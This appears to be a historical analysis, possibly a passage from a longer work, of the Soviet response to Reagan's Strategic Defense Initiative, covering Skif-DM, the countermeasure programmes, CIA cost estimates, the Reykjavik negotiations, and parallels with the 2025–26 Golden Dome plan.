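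Podvig finds no direct evidence that SDI caused this change of plan. He thinks the approaching first flights of Energiya are a more likely reason, though Reagan's programme probably made it easier to ask for money. SDI's influence is clearer in July 1985, when the government wanted a spacecraft to fly as early as 1986, even if it was only a mock-up. The industry wanted to prove it could build complicated systems in space. By the autumn of 1986 the mock-up, Skif-DM, had gained a radar, a low-power aiming laser, targets to release and track, and equipment to test the exhaust system.

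Encyclopedia Astronautica gives Skif-DM a length of 37 metres and a mass of about 80 tonnes, while Arms Control Wonk's *Polyus Skif* cites the satellite tracker Jonathan McDowell for a mass of 100 tonnes. It carried no weapon, and The Space Review's *Plagiarism in several space history articles* calls it "a prototype of a prototype laser system". The government disguised it under the name Polyus, meaning "pole", and *Polyus / Skif-DM* gives its official purpose as experiments in the upper atmosphere.

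Before the launch, officials removed the experiments that most resembled weapons tests. Podvig, following Lantratov, writes that in February 1987 the state commission responsible for the flight cancelled the release and tracking of targets and the test that would have imitated a working gas-dynamic laser. He thinks the Reykjavik summit the previous October was probably the cause, after which Soviet leaders looked more closely at how their own space tests might affect negotiations. The National Interest's *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet 'Death Star'* instead says the orders reached the launch site in January, "just weeks before launch", although the launch was four months away. In a third version, Gorbachev personally ordered the crew not to activate the payload. Arms Control Wonk traces this to Yuri Kornilov, the chief designer at the Salyut bureau, who according to Encyclopedia Astronautica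 invited his readers to "read between the lines".

These accounts may describe different stages of one decision, with an instruction from above in January and the commission's formal action in February. The evidence for the commission's action is better than the evidence for a personal order. On a visit to the launch site in May, Gorbachev apparently said that such tests belonged on the ground, not in space, but the experiments had already been dropped by then. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment.

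On 15 May 1987 Energiya flew successfully and released Skif-DM on a path that fell just short of orbit. The spacecraft was supposed to reach orbit with its own engines. These were in its nose, so it had to turn around first, but it was pointing the wrong way when they fired and never reached orbit.

Podvig attributes Skif's failure to a software error in the guidance system, while Encyclopedia Astronautica attributes it to a faulty inertial sensor, a device that measures a spacecraft's own rotation. The National Interest adds that the sensor came from another satellite and that nobody had tested it properly. Both explanations could describe the same fault if the software misread the sensor, but none of the accounts shows that it did. Podvig's version has the clearest source. The number of articles supporting each version doesn't help decide between them, because popular histories of Skif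 often draw on one another.

Arms Control Wonk suggests that the failure was deliberate. It was convenient, and Podvig agrees that it probably saved Moscow from a diplomatic setback. But the commission had already removed the incriminating experiments, and a leader who wanted to stop the flight could have refused permission. All work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September 1987, although nobody formally cancelled it. Unwanted Soviet projects usually lost their political support and then their funding.

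The rest of the symmetric response slowed at about the same time. Podvig finds no evidence that the beam-weapon research in SK-1000 continued after 1987. A-135 survived because the ABM Treaty allowed it, but it was no longer a high priority. The military had asked for technically unrealistic performance, new estimates showed that the system could do much less than its supporters had claimed in 1985, and the coming agreement to eliminate the Pershing II missiles would remove much of A-135's purpose. The system entered experimental service in December 1989, and its builders finished installing the interceptors around Moscow in 1992.

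### Ways to defeat a defence

The asymmetric response began on 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, when the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence what nuclear forces the country should keep if the two sides agreed on reductions. The Politburo also asked the military and industry to speed up work on countermeasures against a layered American defence, especially the part in space. The military and industry presented two programmes to the Defence Council in July 1987. The leadership approved Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), which dealt mainly with missiles, on 8 August. It approved Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R"), which dealt with attacks on satellites, at about the same time. Some of the projects had begun in 1984 or earlier, many of them under SP-2000, a programme for modernising the nuclear forces.

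Several of the measures would make a missile harder to hit while its engines were burning. New engines would shorten the boost phase. The idealised 25-megawatt laser, which needed 3.3 seconds for each missile, could attack about 54 missiles in a three-minute boost phase but only 30 in 100 seconds. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) noted, however, that faster missiles would need a different type of fuel and a quicker final stage, and might carry less or be less accurate.

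A missile could also spin, so that a laser heated a ring of its skin instead of a single spot. The Heritage Foundation analyst Huber (1985), in *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*, estimated that spinning would triple the time a laser needed. This is right if the beam is as wide as the missile, since a cylinder's circumference is about three times its width. But the idealised laser would make a spot only about 80 cm wide at 3,000 km. On a spinning missile 3 metres across, each patch of skin would be in the beam for about one-twelfth of the time, so the time needed would rise from 3.3 seconds to 38. A heat-absorbing coating would add further delay, but also weight. Huber also pointed out that neither measure would protect a missile from an interceptor that crashed into it.

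The most unusual idea was the "modular missile", which would replace the single second stage of the large SS-18 with eight smaller ones, and that of the newer SS-24 with five to ten. When the first stage fell away, 54 SS-18s would become 432 separate targets, all still under power. The idealised laser would need nearly 24 minutes to attack them all. The designers calculated that the missile could carry almost as much as before, but no flight test confirmed this.

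Other measures applied later in the flight. New decoys would exploit the lack of air in space, but Huber argued that good ones would be hard to make because they would have to match a warhead's shape, temperature and radar reflection. If the attacker put warheads and decoys inside balloons, a weak laser pulse might push the empty balloons further than the full ones. A gliding warhead would avoid this problem by spending most of its flight inside the atmosphere, where it is harder to detect and doesn't have to follow the predictable arc of a warhead coasting through space.

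Protivodeystviye also included plans to help missiles survive an American first strike, which addressed the fear of weakened retaliation more directly than decoys did. One plan was to move SS-24 missiles among many shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit them all. Another was to place small missiles in silos only 0.5 to 1 km apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10 km, and protect them with a short-range defence called Mozyr.

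Kontseptsiya-R was a plan to attack the defence itself. It contained Kontakt, IS-MU and Amulet. IS-MU was an improved version of the existing anti-satellite weapon, which chased its target around the Earth and exploded nearby. Amulet was a new interceptor that would let Moscow's missile defence hit satellites in low orbits. Naryad-V, which belonged to the rival ministry, would put interceptors on SS-19 missiles in ordinary silos and reach satellites as high as 35,000 km.

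The CIA pointed out that the absentee ratio would help an attacker, who might need to destroy only the satellites in position to clear a path for one large launch. Huber replied that the satellites could manoeuvre, shoot back or hide, and recommended 2,000 small ones over 50 large ones. The best anti-satellite weapon therefore depended on what kind of defence the United States would build, which nobody in either country knew in 1987.

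### What the designers built

By 1990 only three anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests. IS-MU got the furthest. The Foreign Ministry tried several times to end it to strengthen its hand in negotiations, but the industry argued that the country would need the weapon, or could at least bargain with it. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, and Russia retired it in August 1993. Naryad-V made one suborbital test flight, in November 1990. Planners had discussed as many as 100 interceptors.

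The third was Albatros, a gliding warhead. It began in February 1987 as a complete new missile from NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development. Podvig says the project was the bureau's way to get one. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the bureau kept the gliding vehicle and flew it twice in 1990.

Kontakt, Kaskad, Kamin and Amulet were still officially active in 1990, although their future was in doubt, and they probably ended soon after the Soviet Union broke up. None of Protivodeystviye's special measures entered service, including the modular missiles, the coatings and the closely spaced silos. Podvig explains that they were contingency plans for use if the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union was also in the middle of replacing its missiles and could not easily include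 new measures until the next generation arrived in the mid-1990s. The plans could reassure the leadership that it had a response available, even if the measures were never built.

### What American analysts expected

Three months after Moscow approved the countermeasures, the CIA reported that it knew of no major new weapons purchases in response to SDI. It expected the Soviets to make the main decisions between 1988 and 1990 for the five-year plan that would begin in 1991. It also estimated what four kinds of response would cost over about ten years, in 1982 prices. The CIA offered these estimates as illustrations rather than predictions, and did not judge whether any of the responses would work.

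| Response | The CIA's example | Cost in rubles | What the Soviet Union did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the defence | Build long-range land-based missiles at full capacity for ten years | 73 billion | Studied ways to improve existing missiles |
| Go around it | 320 bombers, tanker aircraft and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 billion | Studied improved cruise missiles, and helicopters to carry some of them |
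| Attack its satellites | From 200 modified SS-20 missiles to as many as 1,200 interceptors | 3 to 25 billion | Deployed IS-MU and tested Naryad-V once |
| Build a similar defence | 3,200 ground-based interceptors across the country | 50 billion | Finished the Moscow system |

The CIA was right about the overall pattern of more research and no rush to buy weapons. It also reported, apparently from secret sources, that Soviet studies had recommended countering SDI rather than copying it. This became the policy, although the decision of July 1985 had at first leaned towards copying it. The CIA also anticipated the idea behind Naryad-V, an anti-satellite weapon made from an existing missile, but it had in mind the SS-20, a smaller missile than the one Naryad-V used.

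Lambeth and Lewis also saw little sign of a crash effort in January 1988. They thought Moscow was unlikely to abandon the ABM Treaty and would hesitate to spend heavily to counter a programme whose final form nobody could predict. They were right about all of this, but less successful in predicting how the decisions would be made. They expected the General Staff to limit quarrels over programmes and impose a fairly disciplined response. The documents instead describe two ministries with separate packages, overlapping anti-satellite weapons, and a design bureau using the threat from SDI to return to missile work.

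None of these forecasts was fully tested. The purchases the CIA was watching for would have started in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Podvig finds no evidence for the argument, made by some American admirers of Reagan, that Moscow ruined itself trying to keep up with SDI. The most expensive projects in D-20 and SK-1000 were older than SDI and needed no additional resources when they were brought into them. Most of the other projects stayed on paper, and those that went further were among the cheapest. He also finds few flight tests and little deployed hardware.

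Podvig (2013) writes that, by Soviet estimates, the countermeasures would have cost no more than 5 per cent of the country's own version of SDI. In his longer article, however, the 5 per cent is the cost of Kontseptsiya-R alone compared with D-20, and he puts Kontseptsiya-R at less than 1 per cent of SK-1000. Those figures leave out the missile improvements in Protivodeystviye. SK-1000 also included Buran and Mir, so almost any programme would look cheap by comparison. The estimate is good evidence that attacking satellites seemed affordable, but it doesn't cover the whole asymmetric response.

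There is also some evidence of new money for research, which a count of flight tests would miss. The CIA mentions a fivefold increase in funding for "space defense" research in 1984. It also mentions someone who claimed in November 1985 to have received six times as much for SDI-related work as in the previous year. It is unclear from the censored text how much of Soviet science these reports covered. The CIA also says that research usually costs little compared with buying weapons.

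A better argument that SDI had an economic effect is that Soviet leaders could see what a full competition would cost and chose to avoid it. The CIA's paper is the best support for this. A defence like SDI might require several million lines of code, while the largest Soviet military software programs had a few hundred thousand. It would also need the same microelectronics and advanced machine tools that Gorbachev was trying to use to modernise Soviet industry. The CIA thought that an early response based on advanced technology would force him to scale back his plans for industry.

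The CIA's budget figures are more ambiguous. The agency assumed that the economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and that defence would keep its 15 per cent share. If all other military spending stayed flat, Moscow would have about 185 billion rubles over the decade to spend on countering SDI. If other military spending grew by 2 per cent a year, it would have only about 40 billion. Together, these figures imply a defence budget of roughly 125 billion rubles in 1990 and about 1,430 billion over the decade. A limited response, which the CIA estimated would cost under 35 billion, would then have taken about 2.5 per cent of the total. An ambitious one, at more than 100 billion, would have taken at least 7 per cent. That would have been painful, especially for the industries with the worst shortages, which would have borne the burden, but it would not have bankrupted the country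 by itself.

Podvig answers the argument about future costs by pointing out that the efficiency of military spending became a prominent subject in Kataev's notes only around 1988, after the leadership had already chosen its response to SDI. The timing is useful evidence, but the notes come from the department that oversaw the defence industry, where people had little reason to raise the subject. Podvig is also not entirely consistent. In the longer article he writes that by all accounts the leadership was extremely concerned about the burden of military spending, but in 2013 he placed the cost of the arms race "very far down" its list of concerns at the time of Reykjavik.

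The claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is very weak, because it depends on Soviet spending that mostly never took place. It is much more plausible that Gorbachev wanted to avoid an expensive competition in the 1990s, but the cheaper countermeasures gave him a way to do so without giving in to Reagan.

### What outlived SDI

When the Albatros missile was cancelled in 1989, the government replaced it with a simpler one that carried a single warhead. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Moscow institute completed this missile as Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and began deploying a version on trucks in 2006. Russia also tested the Albatros gliding vehicle again in 2004, this time in response to President George W. Bush's missile defences. A vehicle developed from it, Avangard, entered service in December 2019. The upper stage built for Naryad-V was later used to launch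 satellites.

SDI's supporters had hoped that Moscow would be discouraged from investing in missiles that might not get through. Podvig argues that SDI had the opposite effect, and the history of these weapons supports him. The gliding vehicle is stronger evidence than Topol-M, because its designers proposed it specifically to get past an American defence, while Russia would probably have replaced its old missiles anyway.

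In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan to defend the United States against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. Hypersonic gliders like Avangard are among its intended targets. Russian officials have responded much as their Soviet predecessors did. Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump’s Golden Dome as 'provocative'* reports that in January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called the plan "highly provocative". He said it contradicted the link between offensive and defensive weapons, which the preamble to the New START treaty acknowledges. China has accused Washington of undermining strategic stability and risking the weaponisation of space.

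Russian officials have also revived the old complaint about space-strike weapons. In March, according to Kommersant's *Лавров*, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov warned that Golden Dome would put "strike" interceptors in space by 2028. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said in August that the plan included offensive capabilities as well as the declared defensive ones (Sputnik Serbia, *Москва о америчкој „Златној куполи*, 2026). In October, RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry official, Vorontsov, who expected the United States to deploy weapons in space very soon. These objections would apply even if Golden Dome could not stop a full Russian attack.

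Americans still disagree about what the Golden Dome system would cost and when it could work. Vedomosti's *Лавров заявил об угрозе проекта создания системы «Золотой купол»* (2026) compares Trump's figure of $175 billion for the whole project with a Congressional Budget Office estimate of up to $542 billion over 20 years for the space interceptors alone. By August the project's price had risen to $185 billion, according to Moskva 24's *Bloomberg* (2026), which also reported a new phase of interceptor tests. Cameron Chell, the head of a drone company, told Fox News that the dome would take "trillions" to build but was already a bargaining chip.

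The schedule is just as uncertain. Kommersant describes a plan to have satellites for detecting and tracking targets in place by the end of March 2028, which is much easier than having working interceptors in orbit by then. The Pentagon was still narrowing the field of companies at the start of December 2026, when Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported that it had excluded SpaceX and four other contractors from parts of the competition to develop the space interceptors. Russian officials seem unsure what they are facing. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov has asked what kind of dome it will be and which threats it is meant to stop, and said the military would study the plans closely.

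## SDI at the summits and the easing of Soviet demands

Because the Soviet Union feared that its ability to retaliate would be weakened, its diplomats demanded limits on weapons in space as a condition for any cuts in long-range missiles. In the earlier invented example, 200 Soviet warheads get through after an American first strike, but only 100 would if the Soviet Union had first agreed to halve its force. A government that expected its rival to build even a mediocre defence therefore had a reason to put off disarmament, regardless of its views on laser weapons.

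### The return to talks in 1984

In mid-1984 Moscow proposed negotiations on banning space weapons. Washington accepted in July but suggested that the talks also cover offensive missiles, and Moscow refused. Reagan repeated the offer at the United Nations in September. On 27 October Soviet officials met at the General Staff to reconsider. One idea was to delay carrying out any missile agreement reached first until the two governments had also settled space weapons. Podvig thinks this meeting was instrumental in the decision to return to negotiations, which the two governments announced in November.

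Podvig thinks SDI probably made it harder for the Soviet Union to return to the negotiations, although some accounts credit SDI with the return because Soviet negotiators insisted on discussing space. He points out that the military and the defence industry did not specifically consider SDI in their estimates until about 1985, after Moscow had decided to return, and that its positions on missiles were much the same as in 1983. He attributes the insistence on discussing space weapons to the old belief that offence and defence had to be limited together, rather than to any particular worry about SDI.

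This argument is strongest on timing. Its distinction between missile defence in general and SDI in particular is weaker, because by late 1984 SDI was the main American missile defence programme, and Soviet officials could worry about where it would lead without having studied its lasers.

### Geneva and Gorbachev's remark of March 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev first met at Geneva in November 1985. Reagan proposed a 50 per cent cut in the most threatening nuclear weapons, especially those suited to a first strike. In a speech afterwards, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he said he had also offered "open laboratories", which would let Soviet experts check that SDI did not involve offensive weapons.

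Gorbachev was willing to discuss halving strategic weapons. But according to the American record published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he objected that the two foreign ministers had agreed in January to negotiate such cuts together with an agreement to stop an arms race in space. He could therefore present the link as one Washington had already accepted. The summit ended without a deal on either subject. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that the most serious remaining difference was over arms control and its link to SDI.

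Some American officials would have accepted limits on defence in exchange for cuts in offensive missiles. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Shultz tried and failed to persuade Reagan to make this trade. Before the next summit he advised the president to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" on SDI and let them think they had got the overcoat. He meant that the programme had so little ready to test that limits would barely hinder it.

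Gorbachev was also having doubts about his own position. In March 1986 he asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI. He said they could not ignore a dangerous programme, but "should overcome our obsession with it", a remark Westwick takes from the memoirs of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev. It shows that Gorbachev saw the drawback of making everything depend on SDI, but seven months later he still gave up the largest disarmament agreement ever discussed rather than let the Americans test SDI in space.

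### What Gorbachev took to Reykjavik

In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in Iceland or London. Washington expected the meeting to be preparation for a later summit. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a guide to both governments' documents, summarises the instructions Gorbachev gave his staff on 4 October. He asked for proposals with "breakthrough potential" and named the elimination of nuclear weapons as his ultimate goal.

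In its papers for Gorbachev, the military described SDI differently from the scientists. Gerold Yonas, the first chief scientist of the American programme, quotes several of these papers, which put the Soviet Union four or five years behind in research on space-based missile defence. According to the papers, the Americans wanted a defence that would let through at most 0.1 per cent of attacking missiles, or one or two out of 1,400. The military expected full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other such weapons in the second half of the 1990s. It advised holding the Americans to laboratory research in order "to gain the time to conduct analogous work in our own country".

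Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, thinks that the military misled Gorbachev. The papers certainly made the American programme look better than it was, but the dates they predicted were close to those of the Velikhov commission, which had expected no prototypes before about 2000. An adviser could believe that the weapons were more than ten years away and still want to slow them down. The military's stated reason for wanting a delay was to gain time to work on space weapons itself, which undercuts the Soviet claim to want only to keep weapons out of space.

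Gorbachev also had an economic motive. Before leaving for Iceland, he said the Soviet Union was in danger of entering an arms race "beyond our strength", which it would lose. Savranskaya adds that he knew how weak the country was in computing. Podvig describes the leadership as extremely concerned about the burden of military spending on the economy. Gorbachev may have exaggerated the danger to win support for concessions that some colleagues disliked, but he evidently expected the argument to persuade them.

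### The two texts

The leaders met on 11 and 12 October. Gorbachev proposed to halve strategic weapons, remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and have both countries promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. On the second morning they settled most of the intermediate-range missile question. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records a deal that would leave no such missiles in Europe and allow each side 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on US territory. Gorbachev also dropped his demand to count British and French weapons. He then asked when the Americans would start making concessions.

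That afternoon they exchanged drafts on strategic weapons and the ABM Treaty. Both included the ten-year promise and a 50 per cent cut in the first five years. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final meeting shows three differences between the drafts.

| Issue | Soviet draft, with Gorbachev's addition | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| Work on defences during the ten years | No testing of space components in space, and research and testing only in laboratories | "Research, development and testing which is permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
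| Weapons to eliminate in the second five years | All remaining strategic weapons, including bombers | All remaining ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either country may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

The second difference almost disappeared during the conversation. Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said, "We can do that," and Shultz said, "Let's do it." The third difference also seemed manageable, since Gorbachev said that the United States could continue SDI after ten years.

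The two governments disagreed about which tests the ABM Treaty allowed, and the American wording left that question to their negotiators in Geneva. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had dropped the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said they had. Gorbachev offered to let the laboratory work include mock-ups and prototypes. Reagan answered that research starts in the laboratory, but "then you must go outdoors" to try out the results.

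Each leader had promised too much at home to give way. Reagan had told the American public that he would not give up SDI, and he told Gorbachev that his right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a dummy if he let the Americans test a space defence while he destroyed his missiles. When Reagan asked him to allow the tests as a personal favour, Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but this was a matter of principle.

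Reagan and Gorbachev also disagreed about what a defence was for in a world without missiles. Reagan wanted one as insurance in case a madman built nuclear weapons again, and could not see why anyone would object to a shield against weapons that no longer existed. Gorbachev was thinking about the ten years before the last missile was gone. His forces would shrink while American engineers learned how to build a defence, and if disarmament broke down halfway, he would be left with the smaller arsenal. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, had told Nitze during the night that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev doubted the offer, Bateman writes, because the United States would not even share its milk-factory technology.

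### What a laboratory limit would have cost

Reagan said on leaving Iceland that the limit "would have killed our defensive shield", according to press excerpts held by the Reagan Library (1986). Gorbachev said it would only put SDI "in a certain framework". Gorbachev was probably closer to the truth about beam weapons, which the American Physical Society panel estimated still needed a decade or more of research. The limit would have done more harm to kinetic interceptors, which the Pentagon was planning to use in a first defence and would soon have needed to test in space. It would also have stopped the weapons experiments planned for the Soviet Skif-DM.

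Gorbachev repeated his demand without making its scope clear. His draft prohibited tests in space, but in conversation he insisted that all work stay in laboratories, which would also rule out tests on an outdoor range. The American record doesn't show anyone asking which he meant. Near the end he said that if the two sides could agree to ban research in space, he would sign in two minutes.

The Politburo soon chose the narrower meaning. On 30 October it discussed a new position that would allow tests "in the air, on the test sites on the ground, but not in space". Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. Savranskaya and Blanton go further, saying that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That seems too strong, because the new position still banned testing in space, and Reagan had refused any such ban. In November, Shultz met the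 Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Vienna but would not discuss the proposals on what the treaty allowed.

SDI caused the breakdown at Reykjavik, but a compromise on the word "laboratory" might not have saved the wider agreement, which also had opponents in Washington and Moscow. The American directive that followed the summit left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons and kept only the elimination of ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said even this would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. In December, Gorbachev complained that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about his disarmament proposals.

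### Giving up the link for intermediate-range missiles

At Reykjavik Gorbachev had treated all his concessions as one package. In February 1987 he took intermediate-range missiles out of it and offered to settle them without any agreement on SDI. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the Washington summit that December, and so eliminated the whole class of American and Soviet ground-based missiles of that kind. (Podvig's article misdates the summit to September.)

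At the Washington summit, Reagan said that the United States intended to deploy SDI. In Westwick's version, which is taken from later histories, Gorbachev answered, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work," but said that Reagan could go ahead if he wanted to. This was a remarkable change of tone from 14 months earlier, when Gorbachev had refused to let the Americans test it.

Andrei Sakharov is popularly credited with the easing of Soviet demands. He was the physicist whose ideas had made the Soviet hydrogen bomb possible, and he later became the country's best-known dissident. Gorbachev released him from nearly seven years of internal exile in December 1986. In February 1987 Sakharov spoke at a disarmament forum in Moscow, with Gorbachev in the audience, and criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linking it to strategic arms cuts. The decision on intermediate-range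 missiles followed within weeks.

The dates are consistent with Sakharov having influenced the decision, but the decision did not match his advice. He wanted to separate SDI from cuts in strategic weapons, and Gorbachev kept the two linked for another two and a half years. Westwick also doubts that a man who had left nuclear-weapons work in 1968 and had only just returned from exile could reverse national policy by himself. Gorbachev had already been hearing scepticism about SDI from Velikhov and Sagdeev. Sakharov may have played the much smaller role of making the decision easier to defend in public.

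Podvig puts more weight on countermeasures. He argues that the leadership became confident enough to pursue reductions once the military and industry had worked out specific ways to defeat an American defence. Bateman agrees that advisers had persuaded Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures would work. But the leadership received the two countermeasure programmes only in July 1987 and approved them in August, so they cannot have caused the decision in February. Soviet leaders already knew the general argument that countermeasures were cheaper, but they had also known it when Gorbachev refused to sign at Reykjavik. The finished plans more plausibly explain his relaxed manner in Washington.

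A simpler reason is that Soviet intermediate-range missiles had little to do with SDI. They were aimed at Europe and Asia and could not reach the continental United States, so giving them up would not weaken Soviet retaliation against a defended America. In return, the United States would give up the Pershing II missiles that Soviet planners feared. Gorbachev had tied these weapons to SDI to increase his leverage, and after Reykjavik he could see that this was not working. Bateman thinks he also wanted to curb the arms race for the sake of his economic reforms, and that pressure from SDI was not a significant factor. Gorbachev could have acted for these reasons without changing his mind about SDI.

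His government was not ready to forget it. A Central Committee decision of 26 February on tactics in the talks covered, among other things, the need to agree on which tests to allow in space.

### When Soviet opposition ended

Podvig writes that the Soviet Union "effectively dropped the issue" of missile defence at the Washington summit, and that it never became a major issue for START, the treaty on cutting strategic weapons. Westwick thinks historians have focused too much on the INF decision and missed how long Soviet opposition to SDI continued. He points to a Soviet test of an X-ray laser in late 1987 and to the Moscow summit of May 1988, where Gorbachev argued that SDI would lead to space weapons able to hit targets on Earth. An analysis for the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization found that Soviet criticism had become less intense since 1986, but that Soviet officials still appeared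 "unanimous in their public opposition" through 1988.

The laser test may show only that a weapons programme was continuing by momentum, as many Soviet programmes did. Officials could have repeated their public criticism out of habit, since it required no sacrifice. The negotiating record is much stronger evidence, because the Soviet Union gave something up in the talks. Reagan offered a treaty that would have allowed certain missile-defence tests in space, and urged Gorbachev to stop making START depend on SDI. Gorbachev refused both, and Bateman attributes the failure to conclude START before Reagan left office in January 1989 largely to the dispute over SDI.

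Podvig is therefore right that SDI no longer blocked every agreement after 1987, but he dates the end of the problem too early. The link to SDI survived for strategic weapons, where Soviet planners had a military reason for it, because those weapons would have to get through an American defence. Podvig's own account helps explain this, as he finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI and says that it was ready to postpone reductions until the Americans reconsidered.

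The decisive change came in September 1989, when Shevardnadze met the American secretary of state in Wyoming. The Soviet Union announced that it would no longer require an agreement on SDI and the ABM Treaty before completing START. According to Westwick, Shevardnadze acted without the approval of the "Big Five", which included the agencies most hostile to SDI.

He could hardly have done so a few years earlier. In 1986 Gorbachev had only a narrow majority for reform in the Central Committee and had to build support issue by issue. He cleared out the Defence Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in September 1988. Meanwhile, Shevardnadze had been reducing the influence of Gromyko's old guard in the Foreign Ministry. The ministry also set up a scientific council whose experts could dispute the military's technical claims. Gorbachev's growing control fits the events of 1989 better than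 those of February 1987, which came before most of these changes.

The American programme had also become less frightening. Congress and the new administration of George H. W. Bush were less committed to it, and its managers had turned from beam weapons to "Brilliant Pebbles", small interceptors that would orbit separately and find missiles with their own sensors. Westwick stresses that these could not attack targets on the ground, so they should have reassured anyone who feared that lasers in space would strike Moscow. The change was less reassuring for planners who worried that American defences would weaken Soviet retaliation. Brilliant Pebbles were meant to be cheaper and harder to destroy than the orbiting interceptor "garages" they replaced, and deploying them would still have violated the ABM Treaty. If they helped to change Soviet policy, it was probably because the shrinking budget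 made deployment unlikely.

Even then, Moscow continued to link offence and defence. It reserved the right to withdraw from START if the United States went ahead with a missile defence in space.

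## Belief, observed progress and the timing of Soviet decisions

If the Soviet Union was responding to American progress on SDI, its biggest decisions should have followed the most impressive American results. If it was responding to its own beliefs about feasibility, the decisions could have come before the results, and officials who saw the same tests should have disagreed about what to do. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what evidence Moscow could see between 1983 and 1987, and how much each piece revealed about whether the weapons would work.

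In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence that governments give each other, signals and indices. A signal is a statement or gesture that a government can make just as easily when it is false. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to a real capability or intention and is therefore hard to fake. Reagan's speech was a signal, but a successful interception would look like an index, so anyone who wanted to mislead Moscow had a reason to fake an interception.

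### Speeches and budgets

American speeches contained almost no technical evidence. Reagan offered no design in 1983. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes that all the beam weapons the Fletcher team considered had deficiencies that would take many advances to fix. Later claims of rapid progress came from officials who needed money from Congress.

Budgets were better evidence, because money a government spends on one programme can't be spent on something else. For fiscal 1986 the administration asked for more than two and a half times the previous year's budget. The total through fiscal 1993 was over $30 billion, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress.

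This spending showed that Washington was serious about the research, but a government might spend just as much on a technology that later failed. Funding also fell short of the plans. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* reports that in 1984 the programme planned to spend $1,121 million on a chemical laser in space and $1,721 million on two types of ground-based laser. By the end of fiscal 1993 they had received 78 and 72 per cent of the planned amounts, and the chemical laser still needed about two more years of work. Some of the spending also continued older projects. The Army's missile-defence organisation, which contributed to SDI in its first year, received $153 million for its advanced technology programme alone, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1984* (1995).

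### The interception of June 1984

On 10 June 1984 an Army interceptor hit a mock warhead high above the Pacific, the first time a missile defence had destroyed its target by collision instead of with an explosive. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), written by the Army command's own historical office, describes the flight. About 20 minutes after the target took off from California, and after radars had picked it up, the Army launched the interceptor from an island in Kwajalein Atoll. An infrared sensor found the target, and onboard computers kept refining their estimate of its path. Just before the collision, the interceptor opened a net of metal spokes 13 feet across to improve its chances of a hit. The two objects met at a combined speed of more than four miles a second.

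The test showed that an interceptor could guide itself into a single warhead in the midcourse phase. It didn't involve thousands of objects, an enemy attacking the radars, or a missile in the boost phase. The part of the interceptor that hit the target weighed 2,600 pounds. The Fletcher team had assumed that at least 20,000 objects might get past the first layer of the defence. Devices of that weight for 20,000 objects would total about 24,000 tonnes, not counting the rockets.

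The interception was still important news for Moscow, because the Velikhov commission's doubts did not cover a device that worked by collision. It was weaker evidence of how fast SDI was moving, because the Army had chartered the project in March 1977 and three earlier flights had not fully succeeded. Anyone who credited the result to SDI, then five months old, would have thought the Americans could do seven years' work in months.

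### Lasers and satellites, 1985–86

In June 1985 a low-power laser on the Hawaiian island of Maui tracked a small mirror on the space shuttle Discovery. The first attempt had failed because controllers gave the shuttle's computer a figure in the wrong units, and the computer turned the mirror away from the Earth. The second attempt showed that a ground station could keep a weak beam on a cooperative target in orbit.

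On 6 September a chemical laser of more than a megawatt destroyed the second stage of an old Titan missile at White Sands in New Mexico. Engineers had fixed the stage to the ground at short range and put it under a load to imitate the stress of flight. The television pictures were dramatic, but the test did not address physicists' doubts about building such a laser in orbit and holding its beam on a moving missile thousands of kilometres away. Few of them had doubted that a strong beam could wreck a thin metal shell at close range.

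A week later, an American missile fired from an F-15 fighter hit a satellite. Podvig notes that neither of the missile's two test flights in 1984 had included a satellite interception. The missile programme was not part of SDI, although a Soviet planner would naturally have counted both as American work on space weapons.

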